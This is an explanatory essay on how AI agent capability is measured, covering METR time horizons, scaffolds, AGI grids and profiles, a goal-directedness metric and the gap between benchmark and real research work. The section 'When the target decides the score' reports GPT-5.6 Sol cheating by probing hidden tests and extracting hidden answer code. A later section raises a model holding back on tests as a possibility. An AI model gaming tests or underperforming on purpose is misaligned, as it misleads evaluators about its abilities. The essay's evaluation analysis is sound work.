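Few systems are easier to retarget than language-model agents, if we measure a change of target by the length of its description. But retargetability also requires a system to pursue the new target as well as the old one, and these agents often don't. In November 2026 OpenAI published success rates for the agents its own researchers use, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks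 in monitoring a model's training and 72 per cent of technical questions, but only 29 per cent of tasks in building environments for training and testing models and 25 per cent of tasks in writing code to run models for users.

Dhar and colleagues define generality as an average over tasks, so it depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The average is 52 per cent if half the tasks are monitoring and half are writing code to run models, but 74 per cent if nine in ten are monitoring. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved, so a change in the average may partly reflect a change in the mix.

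### The model or the whole agent

Testing a model on practical work requires a harness, which METR, a non-profit organization that tests AI systems, calls a scaffold. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR chooses a scaffold using a small set of practice tasks and fixes any spurious failures. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger set, with limits on time and tokens. The score therefore applies to a particular combination of model, scaffold, prompts and budget.

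The effect of the scaffold varies. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the scaffold raised one model's score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent. METR (2026) found smaller effects when it ran five models on the same software tasks with two sets of testing software. It measured the length of task, in human working time, that each model completes half the time. With the newer software, this length was shorter for OpenAI's o3 (78 minutes, compared with 94) but longer for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (164 minutes, compared with 122). Across individual tasks, only o3 and GPT-4o showed statistically significant differences, and both did better with the older software.

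Using one scaffold for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because it may suit some models better than others. METR slightly modified its scaffold for two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-preview, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Such changes may give a better estimate of what each model can do, but they make it harder to separate the model's contribution from the testers'.

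Commercial products are also harder to compare because one product may use several models. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, but Fable's covers only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine that used a fallback model. Including those nine is more useful to a customer who would also get the fallback model, but a comparison of the two main models needs to exclude them for both.

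### A grid and a profile

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) proposes a grid for comparing AI systems by performance and generality. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine with a human range of intellectual abilities. The rows are levels of performance, and the two columns separate systems for a narrow set of tasks from those for a wide range of non-physical tasks.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
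|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Smart speakers | None |
| Expert | Better than 90 per cent of skilled adults | Grammar checkers | None |
| Virtuoso | Better than 99 per cent of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish | None |

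The grid usefully separates Deep Blue's kind of success from ChatGPT's, but it leaves the choice of tasks to later work. A single cell also doesn't show how much a system's performance varies across tasks. The agents at OpenAI might belong in a higher row for monitoring training than for writing code. A percentile doesn't show how reliable a system is either, as KataGo's losses to weak players demonstrate.

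*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) instead uses a profile that compares a system with a well-educated adult in ten domains from a psychological theory of human abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each domain is worth 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 in total and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories.

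The total depends on weighting all ten domains equally. A system could score 90 by getting 9 in every domain, or by getting 10 in nine domains and 0 for storing memories. The second system would have to start afresh every day. If we multiplied the domain scores, as Armstrong did with his three ratings, its total would be zero.

The profile also depends on whether we test the model or the whole agent. A model that can't store memories may still continue yesterday's work if its harness saves notes to a file. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such aids as workarounds that hide a missing ability. That view is reasonable for someone studying the model, but an employer might care only whether the agent can continue the work.

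### How to fit a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would take, and it serves as a measure of difficulty. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for two hours, because agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The suite METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR records how often an agent succeeds at each task and fits this curve, where t is the length of the task:

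probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

When t equals h, the probability is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the one for Elo ratings, with the logarithm of a task's length in place of an opponent's rating. METR chooses the h and β that make the agent's actual results most probable. It also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so 16 related tasks count as much as four unrelated ones.

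The same curve gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

On METR's older suite of 170 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two values imply a β of about 0.58, which we can use to work out the rest of the curve.

| Length of task for a person | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
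| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

The curve falls slowly, so the model fails at some short tasks and completes some very long ones. An agent with a steeper curve would score higher on the generality metric of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, because its failures would be concentrated on the longest tasks.

### Half the time and four times in five

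A model's 80% horizon is typically much shorter than its 50% horizon. The table compares three models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's figures for GPT-5, and the other figures come directly from METR. The last model was tested on the newer suite.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
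| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | At least 5.2 |

Opus 4.5 has twice GPT-5's 50% horizon, but their 80% horizons are almost the same. Switching from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 would therefore help someone who can tolerate failure half the time much more than someone who needs success four times in five. If we extend the two curves, they cross at a success rate of about 82%, and at 99% GPT-5's horizon would be 29 seconds and Opus 4.5's would be 7 seconds.

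These last figures shouldn't be taken literally. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could greatly change the result.

Even the ratios in the table are uncertain. In a March note, METR (2026) compared several ways of fitting the curve by testing how well each predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The best method used one β for all models, which would make the ratio between the two horizons the same for every model. The difference between the ratios for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 may therefore be mostly noise. The large gap between what each model sometimes does and what it usually does is much better supported.

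Tasks near a model's 50% horizon can also differ widely in how often the model succeeds at them. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on GPT-5 for those, but without that knowledge they would face about even odds on each new task.

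Repeated tests can separate these cases. OpenAI says that, on a benchmark of spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average accuracy could be anywhere from 62.5 per cent, if it got the remaining questions wrong every time, to 92.5 per cent, if it got each of them right four times out of five.

### How firm the numbers are

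Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, close to the upper end of the task lengths in METR's suite. METR's March note shows how much this estimate depends on a few tasks and choices.

| Change to the calculation | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 h |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |

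In the second row, surprisingly, better results on short tasks reduce the horizon. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve fall slowly, which keeps it higher among the longest tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and the 80% horizon almost doubles, to over two hours, as we would expect of a more reliable model.

The third row mostly reflects a few open-ended machine-learning tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original data had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range and their topics were public. A developer could therefore raise a model's horizon by focusing on those topics, perhaps without meaning to.

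METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the 228-task suite, which has no tasks over 30 hours. One of the original study's main authors also wrote in a January note (METR, 2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

The curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxed this assumption using results from 26 models. Difficulty for AI hardly rose with human time between 2 and 30 minutes, but it rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

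In November 2026 METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

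### People as the measuring stick

For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience to attempt the work with the same instructions as the agent and generally the same tools. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If nobody succeeded or nobody tried, a researcher estimates the length.

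Data on how long people take is scarcest for the long tasks on which the best models are now being compared. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the suite expected to take a person at least eight hours. It calculates that 80 per cent of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of researchers' estimates within a factor of four.

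Leaving out people's failed attempts probably makes tasks look shorter than they are, since those who gave up might have needed much longer. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failures raises models' estimated time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. Their doubling rate changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. But the trend could be affected if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

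Another bias works in the opposite direction, because METR's participants come to each task without an employee's background knowledge and so probably take longer. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also criticizes the tasks as contrived and the participants as a very small, biased sample of the researchers' peers. Whether the tasks are contrived matters most for predictions about ordinary jobs. The choice of participants affects the scale itself, because different people would have produced different task lengths.

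An agent's time horizon doesn't show whether it performs better than a person, because the measure counts the agent's failures but not people's. It measures a task's difficulty by how long people took when they succeeded. An agent that succeeds at half of all two-hour tasks could therefore be better or worse than people, who also fail at some of them. A fair comparison would need both success rates on the same tasks, with the same time, tools and information.

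The results also apply mainly to software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and software, doubling every two to six months. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their success rates drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

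For the November update, METR tested models on some work that depends on judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. These comparisons are more direct evidence than a time horizon, but two kinds of task are too few to show how far the weakness extends.

### When the target decides the score

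An automatic test can pass an agent that hasn't done the work. In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, Sol used intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

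METR (2026) calculated Sol's 50% horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model and its behaviour are the same in each row, but the highest value is about 24 times the lowest because the target changes. Sol passed the automatic test far more often than it did the task within the rules.

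Someone buying software should generally treat cheating as failure, because code that only passes the tests may not work. But this can underestimate a model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating avoids assuming the model would have failed, but it removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. For someone trying to secure a computer system, a successful exploit is itself evidence of ability.

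METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models. It also believes that the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat, so even perfect detection would only measure behaviour under particular instructions.

### Whether models use the abilities they have

A model may fail because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't fully use one it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. Maximum entropy goal-directedness gives a low score to a weak system that does its best, because its behaviour is hard to predict from the goal. Everitt and colleagues instead compare a model's results with what its own abilities would allow:

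goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

All three results are averages over many runs. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than it would by acting at random. A score above 1 would mean the testers had underestimated its abilities.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks' heights are random, between 5 and 10 centimetres. The model can measure each block any number of times, but the readings are noisy. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. With four blocks to choose from, the tallest pair averages 17 centimetres.

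Suppose one model measures well enough to build towers averaging 16.8 centimetres, but its towers average only 16.2. Its score is 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or 0.67. Another model measures so badly that it could average at most 16 centimetres, and it reaches that average. It scores 1, although its towers are shorter than the first model's.

To estimate the best possible result, Everitt and colleagues test each ability separately. They ask the model only to estimate a block's height, and they record its errors. A simulation then adds errors of the same size to the heights of the blocks in the tower task and picks the pair with the greatest estimated height.

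In another task, the model is told the height of each block and has to divide the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible. In a harder version, it also has to build the towers. Each action has a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, and there is a 20 per cent chance that an extract from Wikipedia interrupts the work. The final task combines measuring the blocks, planning the towers and building them.

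Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for three, four and five blocks. Their main findings for individual models were as follows.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | The highest scores, but apparently short of 1 on the tasks that required measuring |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Also among the three closest to full goal-directedness |
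| GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | Almost perfect at building when tested on that alone, but no better than the others in the larger task, so their scores there were lower |

The most common mistake was taking too few measurements. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Blocks of 8 and 9 centimetres appear in the wrong order about one time in five when each is measured once, and less than 1 per cent of the time when each is measured nine times. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built its towers without taking any more.

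The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse.

Longer conversations don't fully explain why models do worse on the larger task. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the Gemini models through the separate steps in a single conversation, and the models generally did better than when they had to organize the whole task themselves.

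The method still assumes that models do their best on the short tests. If a model holds back on those tests, its abilities look weaker than they are and its score is too high. A low score could also reflect a competing goal, since developers may have trained the model to give short answers and finish promptly. The study used one simple setting without scaffolds, and it left out reasoning models because they often made up the environment's replies.

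METR's results suggest another problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes used its abilities to pass the test instead of doing the task. If testers scored this as success, the formula would count it as goal-directedness, and the goal-directedness score could even exceed 1. Testers therefore have to check that they are measuring the result they asked for before they use the formula.

### From test tasks to everyday work

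Agents do worse on real work than their time horizons on METR's suite suggest. At OpenAI, they succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March 2026. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore probably about three hours at most, compared with at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's suite.

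In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data of this kind that benchmarks greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks agents can do, and that the gap is growing. An overestimate is plausible because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The size of the gap is less certain because the two figures come from different models and use different definitions of success. OpenAI's researchers may also give their agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate.

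Epoch AI, a research organization, tested six models on tasks from its own employees' work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This is one employer's standard, but it covers the context and judgement that METR's suite mostly leaves out.

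An unreliable agent can still be useful if its mistakes are easy to spot. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once. If four agents each have an independent 46 per cent chance of completing a task, at least one will succeed 91 per cent of the time, and one success is enough if the researcher can recognize it. But if agents always succeed at some tasks and always fail at others, as GPT-5 often did, running four on the same task helps much less. If checking a result takes as long as doing the work, the researcher may save no time.
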